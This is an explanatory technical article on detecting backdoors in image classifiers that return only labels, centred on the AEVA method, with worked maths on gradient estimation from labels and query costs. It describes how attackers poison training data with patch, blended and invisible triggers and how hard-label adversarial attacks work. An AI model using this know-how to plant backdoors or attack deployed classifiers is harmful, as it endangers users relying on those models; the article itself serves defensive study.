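# Detecting backdoors in classifiers that return only a label

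## Backdoored classifiers and what a tester is allowed to see

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a classifier so that it gives a label chosen in advance (the target label) whenever an input carries a certain pattern or change (the trigger). Inputs without the trigger get ordinary answers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack for neural networks and traced the danger to the way people obtain them. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so users often download a finished model or pay a cloud provider to train one, and either supplier can deliver a model with a backdoor.

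A buyer who wants to check a classifier for a backdoor may have very little access to it. In *AEVA*, Guo, Li and Liu (2021) studied the case where the tester can only send the model pictures and read one label for each. Their detection method, adversarial extreme value analysis, works under that restriction.

### A patch of sixteen pixels

For one of their test models, Guo and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as birds, frogs and horses. They picked one of the ten labels at random and trained a ResNet-44, a common type of image network, on data that included poisoned examples, which were pictures with a 4×4 square stamped on them and the chosen label attached. The square covers 16 of the picture's 1,024 pixels, about 1.6%. The trained model gave the chosen label to 99.87% of pictures stamped with the square.

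A short formula describes the stamping:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the original picture as a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colour channels), and x' is the picture with the trigger. The mask m is a list of zeros and ones of the same length. The multiplication goes entry by entry, so the original value stays where the mask is 0 and the pattern Δ replaces it where the mask is 1. For the 4×4 square, the mask has ones in 48 entries (16 pixels × 3 channels) and zeros in the other 3,024. Neither m nor Δ depends on x, so the same square works on a frog and on a truck. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change computed for one particular picture to push it to another label, and it exists even for models that nobody has tampered with.

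The attack success rate measures how reliably the trigger works. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as the share of test pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target label once they carry the trigger. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, also count pictures of the target class. The difference hardly matters when the rate is near 100%, but it matters at lower rates, because with ten equally common classes, a patch that had no effect would score about 10% under the second definition.

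Checking accuracy on ordinary pictures reveals little about a backdoor. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored models to read handwritten digits, one for every way of turning one digit into another, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over a model without a backdoor, and in some cases fell. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. In their traffic-sign experiments, stickers the size of a Post-it note made the models classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, and a real Post-it on a stop sign near the team's office worked too. But with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer might have noticed that drop by comparing the model with a clean one, but most buyers go to a supplier because they don't have one.

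### The attacks that detectors face

Guo and colleagues tested their method against four attacks. In BadNets, the one just described, the attacker stamps a solid patch on some training pictures, changes their labels to the target label, and trains the classifier.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the watermark attack, also known as blending. The attack mixes a pattern k into a picture x as α·k + (1 − α)·x, where α sets how strongly the pattern shows. Chen and colleagues laid a faint Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise over whole photographs of faces, and 115 poisoned pictures in a training set of about 600,000 gave a success rate above 80%. An attacker can keep α low in the training data, where someone might inspect the pictures, and raise it when using the backdoor. The AEVA experiments use a much smaller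 pattern, a 4×4 square at α = 0.1, so each affected pixel moves a tenth of the way towards the pattern.

Both attacks leave mislabelled pictures in the training data, such as a frog marked "bird", which a person inspecting the data may spot. An attacker can avoid this by poisoning only pictures that already belong to the target class, but this works poorly because the network can recognise a bird by its features without the trigger. Tsipras and colleagues found that even with a quarter of the pictures poisoned, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. Their label-consistent attack first distorts the correctly labelled pictures slightly, so that they become hard to classify, and then adds the trigger. The network relies on the trigger because it is easier to learn.

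Invisible attacks hide the trigger itself. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to do this. The first writes the trigger into the least significant bits of the pixel values, where a change from 138 to 139 is too small to see. The second computes a trigger under a penalty that keeps it faint and lets it take an irregular shape.

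All these ways of hiding a trigger are meant to fool people who inspect the training data or incoming images. A tester who only queries the finished model sees neither, so a faint trigger is not necessarily harder for that tester to find. The number of pixels the trigger covers matters more, at least for methods that search for small triggers.

### What comes back from a query

A query is one input sent to the model and the answer it returns. Gu and colleagues describe how the network's last step produces a probability for each class, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Testers differ in how much of this process they can observe.

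A model whose target label is "bird" might, for example, give a picture of a horse a probability of 0.93 for "horse", 0.04 for "deer" and 0.001 for "bird". A tester with hard-label access receives only the word "horse", while a tester with score access receives all ten probabilities. A tester with white-box access has the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and can use them to compute the activation of every neuron and the gradient. The gradient here is a list of 3,072 numbers giving how fast the probability of "bird" changes as each entry of the picture changes.

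Suppose the tester now pastes half of the trigger onto the horse and the probability of "bird" rises to 0.05. With score access, the tester sees a fiftyfold rise and knows to examine this corner of the picture more closely. With hard-label access, the tester still sees "horse", and will until "bird" becomes more probable. A white-box tester could have used the gradient to find how to change the image to make "bird" more probable, without pasting anything. That tester may also find plainer evidence inside the model. In their traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present.

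The literature uses "black-box" for several of these situations, so a tester can learn little from the word in a title about whether a method will run on a given service. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) use it in the title of *DeepInspect*, but as Guo and colleagues point out, their detector needs the model's parameters to train a second network that generates candidate triggers. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, noting that DeepInspect is "black-box" in the sense that the tester has no clean data, but still uses gradients. Their detector, B3D, doesn't use gradients but assumes that every query returns the full list of probabilities. Popovic and colleagues put B3D and AEVA in one "black-box" category, although B3D needs scores and AEVA needs only labels.

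A tester probably won't have access to the model's weights. Dong and colleagues point to governments, hospitals and banks that buy face recognition or medical image analysis as a service. The vendor protects its intellectual property by offering only an API, which accepts inputs and returns predictions, and an outside inspector hired by the buyer may get no further access. Popovic and colleagues add the case of a model delivered as a sealed executable file.

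The case for hidden scores is weaker. Guo and colleagues state briefly that neither parameters nor scores are practical to obtain from models in embedded devices and cloud services. This is plausible for a device that only opens a door or names a road sign. But a cloud vendor decides what its service returns, and a large customer might be able to bargain for the probabilities. Label-only testing is best seen as a fallback for when such bargaining fails.

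In Guo and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can poison any amount of the training data, targets one specific label, and leaves accuracy on normal pictures intact. The tester has neither the training data nor the parameters, but does have 40 clean images of each class, or 400 for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The threat model doesn't limit the number of queries, and the method requires the tester to set pixel values exactly. An online service would usually allow this and charge for each query. A model that only takes input from a camera might not, since the tester would have to hold pictures up to the lens.

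### A suspect model and a suspect input

With these means, the tester has to decide whether the model contains a backdoor and, if so, which label is infected, meaning which one the attack targets. Some defences instead examine each picture sent to a model already in use and reject those that appear to contain a trigger. Popovic and colleagues rule out these defences for safety-critical systems, because a developer cannot wait until an attacker strikes a user to discover the backdoor. They want to know whether the model has one before anyone deploys it.

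Filters and model tests also rely on different evidence. A filter receives the trigger if the attacker uses the backdoor, but it must decide about that single picture. A model test such as AEVA can use many queries but doesn't have the trigger. Knowing that "bird" is infected doesn't show which future pictures labeled "bird" are genuine, and a filter that finds nothing for a month may be protecting either a clean model or a backdoored one that nobody has attacked yet.

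### Working backwards to the trigger

The usual way to test a model without knowing the trigger is to try to reconstruct it. Trigger inversion searches for the smallest pattern that sends many different pictures to one label. Dong and colleagues credit the formulation to *Neural Cleanse*, a white-box detector from 2019. For a suspected label y, the tester looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

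Σᵢ ℓ( φ((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·Δ, y) ) + β·‖m‖₁

The xᵢ are the tester's clean pictures, and φ is the probability that the model gives to y when the candidate trigger is on the picture. The loss ℓ is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is about 6.9 when the probability is 0.001 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. The first term is small only if the candidate works on nearly all the pictures. In the second term, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, which measures how much of the picture the candidate covers, and β sets how much weight size gets relative to success. The tester solves the problem once for each label, so ten times for CIFAR-10.

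A solution exists for every label, infected or not. For example, a mask that covers the entire picture, with a photograph of a cat as the pattern, makes the classifier label every picture "cat". Infected labels differ in how far the search can shrink the mask. For an uninfected label, the pattern has to outweigh the features that mark the other pictures as frogs, ships and horses, which normally takes a large part of the image. For an infected label, sixteen pixels are enough because the classifier learned a shortcut in training. If nine masks are similar in size and the tenth is far smaller, the tenth label is suspect.

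The inference assumes that the trigger is small and that all triggered pictures go to the same label. Dong and colleagues justify the first assumption by noting that attackers want inconspicuous triggers, which for a patch means small ones. A large patch would not stand out in the comparison. The second assumption does not hold for the digit models Gu and colleagues built, in which the trigger made the model label each digit as the next one up.

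Finding a small trigger also does not prove that anyone planted it. Researchers have found single perturbations that cause models without backdoors to misclassify many different images. Popovic and colleagues count any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. That rule is sensible for someone deciding whether to install a model, but it would be weak grounds for accusing the vendor.

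A tester who sees only labels cannot run this search, because computing the loss requires φ. The tester could count how many pictures a candidate trigger flips, but a slightly better candidate usually flips no additional pictures, as Popovic and colleagues observe, so the count does not show how to improve the trigger. The tester can estimate gradients from labels, but only close to the point where the answer changes to the suspected label, and Guo and colleagues note that it is hard to bring pictures there with an unknown trigger. AEVA therefore computes a separate adversarial perturbation for each picture instead of searching for one shared trigger. Attackers of ordinary models had already learned to compute such perturbations from labels.

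## Estimating a gradient from labels alone

Suppose a tester suspects that "bird" is the target label and sends the model 200 copies of the horse picture, each with a small random change. The model labels all 200 "horse", whether the change raised or lowered the probability of "bird", so the labels give no information about the slope. The same queries are informative if the tester starts from a picture on the decision boundary of "bird". There, a small change that favours "bird" produces the label "bird" and one that disfavours it produces some other label, so each answer gives one bit of information about the slope.

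*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses this observation to attack ordinary classifiers, and Guo and colleagues reused its gradient estimate in AEVA. The attack starts from a picture that already has the target label and moves it closer to the original in rounds. In each round it finds the boundary, estimates the gradient there, takes a step along the estimate, and returns to the boundary.

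### Finding the boundary

Let x be the horse and w any picture that the model labels "bird". AEVA's tester has clean pictures of every class, so w is easy to come by. The tester blends the two as

z = (1 − α)·x + α·w

The blend is the horse at α = 0 and the bird at α = 1. The label changes to "bird" somewhere in between, and the tester finds that point by binary search. The tester first queries the blend at α = 0.5. If the classifier returns "bird", the change lies between 0 and 0.5. Otherwise, it lies between 0.5 and 1. Each further query halves the interval. The search ends on the "bird" side, so the final picture still has the wanted label.

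Chen and colleagues stop when the interval is shorter than d^(−3/2), where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, that is about 0.000006, which takes 18 queries to reach. For Tiny ImageNet, whose 64 × 64 pictures have 12,288 values, it takes 21. Finding the boundary takes fewer queries than the steps that follow.

### Averaging the signs

At a boundary point z, the tester draws B random directions u₁ to u_B. Each direction is a list of d numbers with a Euclidean length of 1, and all directions are equally likely. The tester sends the B pictures z + δ·u_b, where δ is a small number that sets the size of the change. The sign s_b is +1 if the model labels the b-th picture "bird" and −1 if it gives any other label. The estimate is

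ĝ = (1/B) · Σ s_b·u_b

The average includes each direction that leads into "bird" unchanged and reverses each one that leads out, since the opposite direction normally leads in. All B terms therefore lean slightly towards "bird", and their sideways parts mostly cancel because they point in random directions.

The estimate approximates the gradient of a margin S, the probability of "bird" minus the largest probability among the other labels. S is positive where the label is "bird" and zero on the boundary. Guo and colleagues write the estimate as the gradient of the probability of "bird" and place the boundary where that probability is 0.5, which is exact for two labels. With ten labels, "bird" and "horse" can tie at 0.4 each, and the labels can then be used to estimate how the difference between those two probabilities changes. Labels alone give only the direction of the gradient, not its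 steepness.

The tester then moves from z along the estimated gradient to z + ξ·ĝ/‖ĝ‖. In round t, Chen and colleagues start with a step size ξ of 1/√t times the distance between z and x, and halve it until the model labels the new picture "bird". The new picture lies deeper inside the "bird" region, so a second binary search between it and the horse can end closer to the horse than z was.

Chen and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to a point where the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle, assuming two classes, exact gradients and steps that shrink slightly faster than those above. There, the perturbation z − x is parallel to the gradient, so the same pixels dominate both. An attacker only needs the perturbation to be small, but a tester checking whether it is concentrated on a few pixels needs its shape to be right, and the shape comes from the gradient estimates.

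### Curvature and the size of the change

The estimate has sampling error, which shrinks as the number of directions B grows. It also has bias, which remains however large B is, because δ can't be zero and real boundaries curve. If the boundary bends between z and z + δ·u_b, the sign can be wrong.

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 limits the damage. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are perpendicular, and for the expected estimate and the true gradient it satisfies

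cos ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

Here ‖∇S‖ is the length of the true gradient at z, and L measures curvature. The gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two nearby points. The proof divides the sphere of possible directions into three parts. In a cap around the gradient, the slope is steep enough that the sign is +1 regardless of curvature, and in the opposite cap the sign is always −1. The third part is a thin band between the caps, where directions are almost parallel to the boundary and the slope is so weak that the label may depend on curvature. The proof assumes the worst case for the labels in this band and bounds the band's area, which shrinks with δ.

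As δ approaches 0 the bound approaches 1, and Guo and colleagues cite this limit as their reason for setting δ to 0.01. But the bound guarantees little at that value. With d = 3,072 and directions of length 1, it is positive only if L is below about 3% of ‖∇S‖, meaning that the gradient changes by less than 3% of its length when the picture moves a distance of 1 (with pixel values running from 0 to 1). Nobody has shown that AEVA's test models are that smooth. Chen and colleagues instead set δ to D/d, where D is the distance between the original picture and the binary search's starting picture. The d² then cancels, leaving 1 − (9/8)·(L·D/‖∇S‖)². If the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length over the distance D, the cosine is at least 0.989.

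The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee, and the method can work even where that guarantee doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues attacked a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that classified handwritten digits after a first step had turned every pixel into 0 or 1. Such a model has no gradient in the ordinary sense. When pixels above 0.1 counted as 1, the attack still fooled the model on about 96% of the digits with altered images within a distance of 3 of the originals, using 1,000 queries. When the threshold was 0.5, the model was harder to fool, and the attack needed 25,000 queries to reach a 99% success rate at that distance.

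### Just off the boundary

A binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, and in high dimensions even a tiny miss matters. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly parallel to the boundary, because its component along the gradient is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A change of size 0.01 therefore moves the picture only about 0.00018 towards or away from the boundary. If z lies three times that distance inside the "bird" region, the classifier labels almost every copy "bird".

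Chen and colleagues show that if h is the distance from z to the boundary, the share of copies that land on the other side is at most (2/c)·exp(−c²/2), where c = √(d − 2)·h/δ. In the example c is 3 and the bound is 0.7%, or one or two copies out of 200, so nearly all the queries are wasted.

Their choices of δ and of the stopping point for the binary search keep c at about 1 or below. Even in the worst case, then, roughly 16% of the copies cross the boundary. Such an uneven split still adds noise, which they reduce by subtracting the mean sign s̄:

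ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (s_b − s̄)·u_b

Suppose the classifier labels 168 of 200 copies "bird" and 32 something else. The mean sign is 0.68. Subtracting it gives each "bird" answer a weight of 0.32 and each of the others a weight of −1.68, so the rarer, more informative answers count for more. If all the copies get the same label, every weight is zero, and so is the estimate. The plain average would instead return the mean of 200 random directions, which looks like a gradient but contains no information about the real one.

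For a flat boundary with d = 3,072 and B = 200, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.20 when z lies exactly on the boundary. At c = 1, it falls to 0.12 for the plain average but only to 0.17 with the mean subtracted. Chen and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean reduces the variance once the mean sign exceeds a threshold on the order of 1/√B, which is 0.07 for 200 copies.

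They also tested both choices on a CIFAR-10 network whose true gradients they could compute. They tried five values of δ, ranging from a hundredth of their chosen value to a hundred times it, and their chosen value gave the highest average cosine similarity to the true gradient. Subtracting the mean helped, especially when δ was badly chosen. Their δ in this test was ten times the value given by the formula in their main text, so missing the boundary slightly matters even less.

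AEVA subtracts the mean sign too. Guo and colleagues then divide the estimate by the sum of its absolute values, because they want a perturbation whose absolute values have a small sum. This rescales the estimate without changing its direction, so it removes none of the noise in that direction.

### How accurate 200 queries are

Chen and colleagues set B to 100·√t in round t, so the fourth round uses 200 copies and the twenty-fifth uses 500. Guo and colleagues use 200 samples for each estimate. Neither paper gives a formula for how close such an estimate comes to the true gradient, but one is easy to derive for a flat boundary.

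Let n be the direction of the true gradient, with length 1. On a flat boundary the sign s_b is +1 exactly when u_b has a positive component along n, so the product s_b·u_b never points backwards. Its component along n is the absolute value of that of u_b, which for a random direction averages about √(2/(πd)). For CIFAR-10 this is 0.0144. Almost all the rest of u_b's length points sideways, in a random direction. The average of B random sideways pieces, each about 1 long, has a length of about 1/√B, or 0.071 for 200 copies. The estimate is thus the long side of a right-angled triangle, with 0.0144 along the gradient and 0.071 across it. In general

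expected cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + πd/(2B))

With AEVA's 200 samples, this gives a cosine of 0.20 for CIFAR-10 and 0.10 for Tiny ImageNet, or angles of about 78 and 84 degrees from the true gradient. As long as the number of samples B is small compared with the input dimension d, the cosine grows only with the square root of B. Reaching 0.9 on CIFAR-10 would take about 20,600 queries for a single estimate, about a hundred times as many as AEVA uses.

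*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supports the formula. It derives the expected cosine for an estimator that also averages signed directions but makes them all perpendicular to one another. For d = 3,072 and 200 directions, the result is 0.204, against 0.200 for independent draws. The advantage grows with the number of queries because perpendicular directions do not overlap. A complete set of 3,072 gives 0.80, compared with 0.62 for the same number of independent draws. Averaging three complete sets, at 9,216 queries, would give about 0.92. A tester using perpendicular directions could therefore get by with fewer than half of the 20,600 queries that independent draws require.

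A cosine of 0.20 is poor, but an attacker can still use the estimate. The errors perpendicular to the true gradient point in different directions from round to round and partly cancel, while the small correct components add up.

### When the gradient sits on a few pixels

The cosine treats all input values alike. To tell whether a few pixels dominate the gradient, a tester needs to know how clearly those pixels stand out, which depends on how many values the gradient is spread over.

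Suppose the gradient lies evenly on k of the d input values and is zero on all the others. This is an idealisation, and the calculation, like the one for independent draws, is in neither Chen and colleagues' paper nor Guo and colleagues'. The gradient direction n then has entries of size 1/√k. The estimate's expected entry at each of the k values is √(2/(πd))/√k. The noise in every entry has a standard deviation of about 1/√(Bd), because a random direction of length 1 has entries of typical size 1/√d and the average runs over B of them. The ratio of signal to noise for one input value is therefore

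√(2B/(πk))

The ratio does not depend on the dimension d. A 4×4 colour patch covers k = 48 values, so 200 queries give a ratio of 1.6 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For a gradient spread over a whole CIFAR-10 picture, k is 3,072 and the same number of queries gives a ratio of 0.2.

The two formulas agree. In units of the noise, the squared signal of the patch is 48 × 1.63², or about 127, and the squared noise over the whole picture is 3,072. The squared cosine should then be 127/(127 + 3,072), or 0.040, and its square root is 0.20 as before. Concentrating the gradient in the patch doesn't make the estimate more accurate overall, but it puts the same amount of signal where a tester can find it.

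One estimate is too noisy to locate the patch. The largest of the 3,024 values outside the patch would by chance reach about 3.7 times the noise level, and the largest of the 48 inside would reach about 3.9. The patch would hold about 3% of the estimate's total absolute weight, only twice its share of the picture's area. But if the gradient keeps its direction over ten rounds, the combined 2,000 queries raise the signal-to-noise ratio inside the patch to 5.2, and nearly the whole patch rises above the highest noise. For a gradient spread over the whole picture, the same queries would give a ratio of only 0.6.

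Real gradients are less even than this. If a quarter of the patch's values carried the whole gradient, the ratio from a single estimate would be 3.3, which favours a detector that looks at the largest entry. Larger triggers lower the ratio. For a 14×14 patch with an even gradient it is below 0.5, which is one reason to expect larger triggers to be harder to detect. The calculation also assumes that a backdoor concentrates the gradient on the trigger's pixels.

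### Getting more from each query

In 2019, HopSkipJumpAttack greatly improved on its main predecessor, Boundary Attack, which walks along the boundary at random and discards every step that leaves the wanted class. HopSkipJumpAttack uses those failed steps as the −1 terms of its average. In Chen and colleagues' targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the median distance between the perturbed and original pictures after 5,000 queries was 0.41 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 5.91 for Boundary Attack. A standard white-box attack, which has full access to the weights, averaged 0.33. HopSkipJumpAttack did far worse relative to white-box attacks on ImageNet, whose pictures had 150,528 values each. Its median distance there was 10.95 after 20,000 queries, against 0.96 for a white-box attack.

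Later attacks have lowered these counts. Sign-OPT, from 2020, instead looks for the direction from the original picture in which the boundary is nearest. Its predecessor, OPT, ran a new binary search to measure the distance to the boundary in every direction it tried. As Ma and colleagues explain, Sign-OPT needs only one query to compare a new direction with the current one. It takes the distance to the boundary in the current direction, moves that far in the new direction, and reads the label. If the picture is already in the wanted class, the boundary is nearer in the new direction. Each query still returns only one bit, and Sign-OPT averages signed directions as HopSkipJumpAttack does, so it has the same sampling error.

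QEBA, also from 2020, reduces the sampling error by drawing the random directions from a smaller space, such as that of smooth, low-frequency patterns. If that space has m dimensions and contains the gradient, m replaces d in the formula for the cosine. If it contains only part of the gradient, the cosine is also multiplied by that part's length as a fraction of the full gradient's length.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with a new one, ARS-OPT. ARS-OPT adds momentum, a running total of earlier estimates, to Sign-OPT. It makes each new estimate at a point slightly ahead, between the current direction and the momentum. A variant, ARS-OPT-S, also draws its directions from a smaller space. The table gives the mean distance from the original in targeted attacks on Inception-v4,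 an ImageNet network, over 1,000 pictures with 268,203 values each.

| Method | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 79.00 | 32.95 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | 65.20 | 27.53 | 16.28 |
| QEBA | 58.31 | 18.00 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT | 65.53 | 24.02 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 59.15 | 15.37 | 7.38 |

ARS-OPT-S needed 8,000 queries to get about as close as HopSkipJumpAttack did with 20,000. QEBA had already achieved most of that saving in 2020, with between 8,000 and 10,000 queries. Xu and colleagues also prove a faster rate of convergence for an idealised version of their method than for Sign-OPT, but the proof assumes that the distance to the boundary is a convex function of the direction, which should not be expected of a neural network.

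Momentum looks useful for a backdoor test because it accumulates evidence over rounds, which helps a patch stand out from the noise. Searching a smaller space is riskier. ARS-OPT-S uses a space with 9,408 dimensions, which raises the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients from 0.02 to at most 0.12 with 200 directions. This limits the search to smooth perturbations, which is acceptable to attackers because any small perturbation will do, but a backdoor trigger can be far from smooth.

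Suppose a tester on CIFAR-10 changes the image only in uniform blocks of 4×4 pixels, which leaves 192 dimensions. If the gradient is uniform and fills exactly one block, the cosine with 200 queries rises from 0.20 to 0.63. If the same patch straddles four blocks, the cosine is 0.32, and the estimate spreads the peak over 8×8 pixels. If the gradient alternates between plus and minus in a checkerboard pattern, it averages to zero within each block, and the tester can't detect it. The distances in the table measure the size of a perturbation, not whether its peaks are in the right place.

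Another group of methods uses gradients from surrogates, which are models for the same task whose weights the attacker has. With two surrogates, Ma and colleagues' Prior-OPT reached a mean distance of 42.63 on the same network after 2,000 queries, well below every method in the table. By 20,000 queries its distance was down to 17.98, but Sign-OPT's was by then lower. A buyer could download surrogates too, but a surrogate without the backdoor should not react to the trigger, so its gradient would mostly reflect ordinary features. This would probably do little harm, since the surrogate's gradient is only one of the directions that the estimate combines.

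*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still describes methods that sample the gradient at the boundary as needing many queries. It includes among them TtBA, a recent method that combines the gradient estimate with the current direction of the perturbation. Other attacks use the geometry of the boundary, and some of these, such as SurFree, don't estimate a gradient. *GuidedRay* (2026) works with labels and some images of the target class, which is what AEVA's tester has. Like a smooth subspace, a geometric method would be of little use to a detector if it produced a short perturbation whose largest values were in the wrong place.

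### Unreliable answers and guarded services

All of this assumes that the same picture always gets the same label. Some models add random noise to their inputs as a defence, so their labels vary near the boundary. A single wrong label sends a binary search into the wrong half of the interval, and the search can't recover. Chen and colleagues had this problem with a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the input. Their attack was unstable until they stopped the binary search much earlier, at an interval of 0.01. It then succeeded on 93% of handwritten digits within a Euclidean distance of 3, using 2,000 queries.

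The averaging step is less sensitive to wrong labels. If each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the direction, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p while the noise stays the same, so the tester needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many queries. That is 1.6 times as many at p = 0.1 and four times as many at p = 0.25. But the error rate is usually highest at the boundary, where the tester has to make the estimate. PopSkipJump (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) extends HopSkipJumpAttack to models with random outputs by adjusting the number of queries to the amount of noise.

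A service can also obstruct a tester deliberately. Chen and colleagues mention that an operator might treat a stream of nearly identical pictures as fraud, restrict queries near the boundary, or answer "unknown" when the model's confidence is low. Answering "unknown" would not stop a tester, who could read the signs just as well at the boundary between "unknown" and "bird", although the perturbation that reaches it will be larger.

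Rate limits matter less for one estimate than for many. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote. At that rate, the 200 queries of an AEVA estimate take about seven seconds and the 20,600 needed for a cosine of 0.9 take about eleven minutes, but a full test repeats the estimate for many pictures, rounds and labels. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) considers cases where some queries may need to be limited more strictly than others. An attacker might need to keep down the number of answers that raise an alarm, whereas an inspector with the vendor's permission can usually count all queries equally.

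## Why a backdoor concentrates the adversarial perturbation

A noisy gradient estimate can reveal a trigger only if the true gradient is much stronger on the trigger's pixels than elsewhere. Guo and colleagues argue in two steps that a backdoor causes this. They first replace trigger inversion with a search for an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which a tester can carry out using only labels. This step is weaker than it looks. They then use two simplified models and an experiment to argue that a backdoor concentrates this perturbation on a few pixels, but this argument depends more on the experiment than on the proofs.

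### Why trigger inversion stalls

Trigger inversion has worked fairly well when the tester has gradients. In TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, it gave acceptable results in more than half of the test rounds, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The search can start from a random patch because every small change to the patch slightly changes the probability of "bird".

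When a classifier returns only labels, small changes to a random patch don't flip the label of any picture. The search therefore has no signal to guide it until it finds, by chance, a patch that already flips the labels of some pictures.

The tester could try patches one by one. But even if every pixel is either black or white, a 4×4 square in a CIFAR-10 picture can have 65,536 patterns and 841 positions, which makes about 55 million patches. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) analyses a search of this kind. The tester has a list of H possible backdoored models, each with a different working trigger, and doesn't know which is real. If the tester learns only whether each answer was the target label, a failed trigger rules out just one model, so the tester needs H − 1 queries in the worst case.

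Knowing which wrong label a model returned can help. Hwang and Seok arranged the wrong labels in one set of 24 models so that 4 queries are enough instead of 23. In a second set, the same wrong labels are equally common but less informative, and the tester needs 7 queries. The numbers were the same for trained CIFAR-10 networks. A real buyer has no list of candidate models, but the search may be easier because patches that resemble the planted one often work too.

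A gradient estimated from labels doesn't help with trigger inversion either. The tester estimates it at a blend of a horse image and a bird image, rather than at a horse image with a small patch. The gradient describes how to change that one blend, but trigger inversion needs a patch that also works on images of frogs and trucks.

### Replacing the patch with a perturbation

Guo and colleagues start by rearranging the formula for a triggered picture:

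x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ = x + μ − m·x, where μ = m·Δ

The new variable μ contains the trigger's values inside the mask and zeros elsewhere. In x + μ, the trigger is added to the original pixels, whereas in x' it replaces them. The two pictures differ by m·x, the part of the original picture under the patch. If the tester ignores this difference, the unknown mask drops out and the tester only has to find μ.

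Lemma 1 limits the error from ignoring it. For a differentiable function f and a change h to the picture,

|f(x + h) − f(x)| ≤ C·‖h‖₁

where C is at least as large as the steepest slope of f along any single input value. The change in f is a sum of slopes times changes, and no slope exceeds C. Guo and colleagues apply this to the loss ℓ, with h = −m·x. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so ‖m·x‖₁ is at most the number of ones in the mask. They equate that number with ‖μ‖₀, the count of nonzero entries in μ, which is 48 for a 4×4 colour patch. This gives

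ℓ(φ(x', y)) ≤ ℓ(φ(x + μ, y)) + C·‖μ‖₀

A μ that makes the right side small also makes the loss of the triggered picture small. Minimising a count is a hard combinatorial problem, so Guo and colleagues replace ‖μ‖₀ with the L1 norm ‖μ‖₁, the sum of absolute values. This is a common substitution, because the L1 norm changes smoothly with the size of each entry and still favours solutions with many zeros. Adding up over the tester's pictures gives their Equation 6, where λ sets the weight of the penalty:

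minimise Σᵢ ℓ(φ(xᵢ + μ, y)) + λ·‖μ‖₁

This is an ordinary adversarial attack towards label y, except that all pictures share one perturbation.

The bound fails for an all-black patch. Such a patch has Δ = 0, so μ and the count of its nonzero entries are both zero. The inequality would then mean that covering part of a picture in black can never raise the loss, which is false for a patch over a bird's head. Counting the ones in the mask instead would repair the inequality, but it would also bring back the mask that the substitution was meant to remove.

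The constant C causes more trouble. Lemma 1 applies to μ as well as to m·x, so adding μ to a picture can lower the loss by at most C·‖μ‖₁. If no entry of μ is larger than 1, that is at most C·‖μ‖₀, which is the penalty. The right side of the inequality is therefore never lower than its value at μ = 0. Any C large enough to make the bound true makes μ = 0 the best solution, for infected and clean labels alike. The search can find a nonzero μ only if the penalty weight λ is smaller than C, and the objective is then no longer a proven upper bound on the loss of the triggered pictures. Guo and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. Their derivation is best read as a reason to try adversarial perturbations rather than a proof that they will work.

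### One perturbation per picture

In Equation 6, Guo and colleagues define the problem as finding one perturbation that works on every picture. But in Algorithm 1, the procedure they run, they find a separate perturbation for each picture. This difference matters because a perturbation that works on a single picture exists for every label of every model, with or without a backdoor.

Separate perturbations also have an advantage that the derivation misses. For a picture xᵢ, take

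μᵢ = m·(Δ − xᵢ)

Adding the perturbation μᵢ to the picture xᵢ gives exactly the triggered picture. The values of μᵢ vary with the picture, but they always fall on the same 16 pixels. If the attack success rate is 99.87%, such a perturbation makes the classifier return the infected label for almost every picture.

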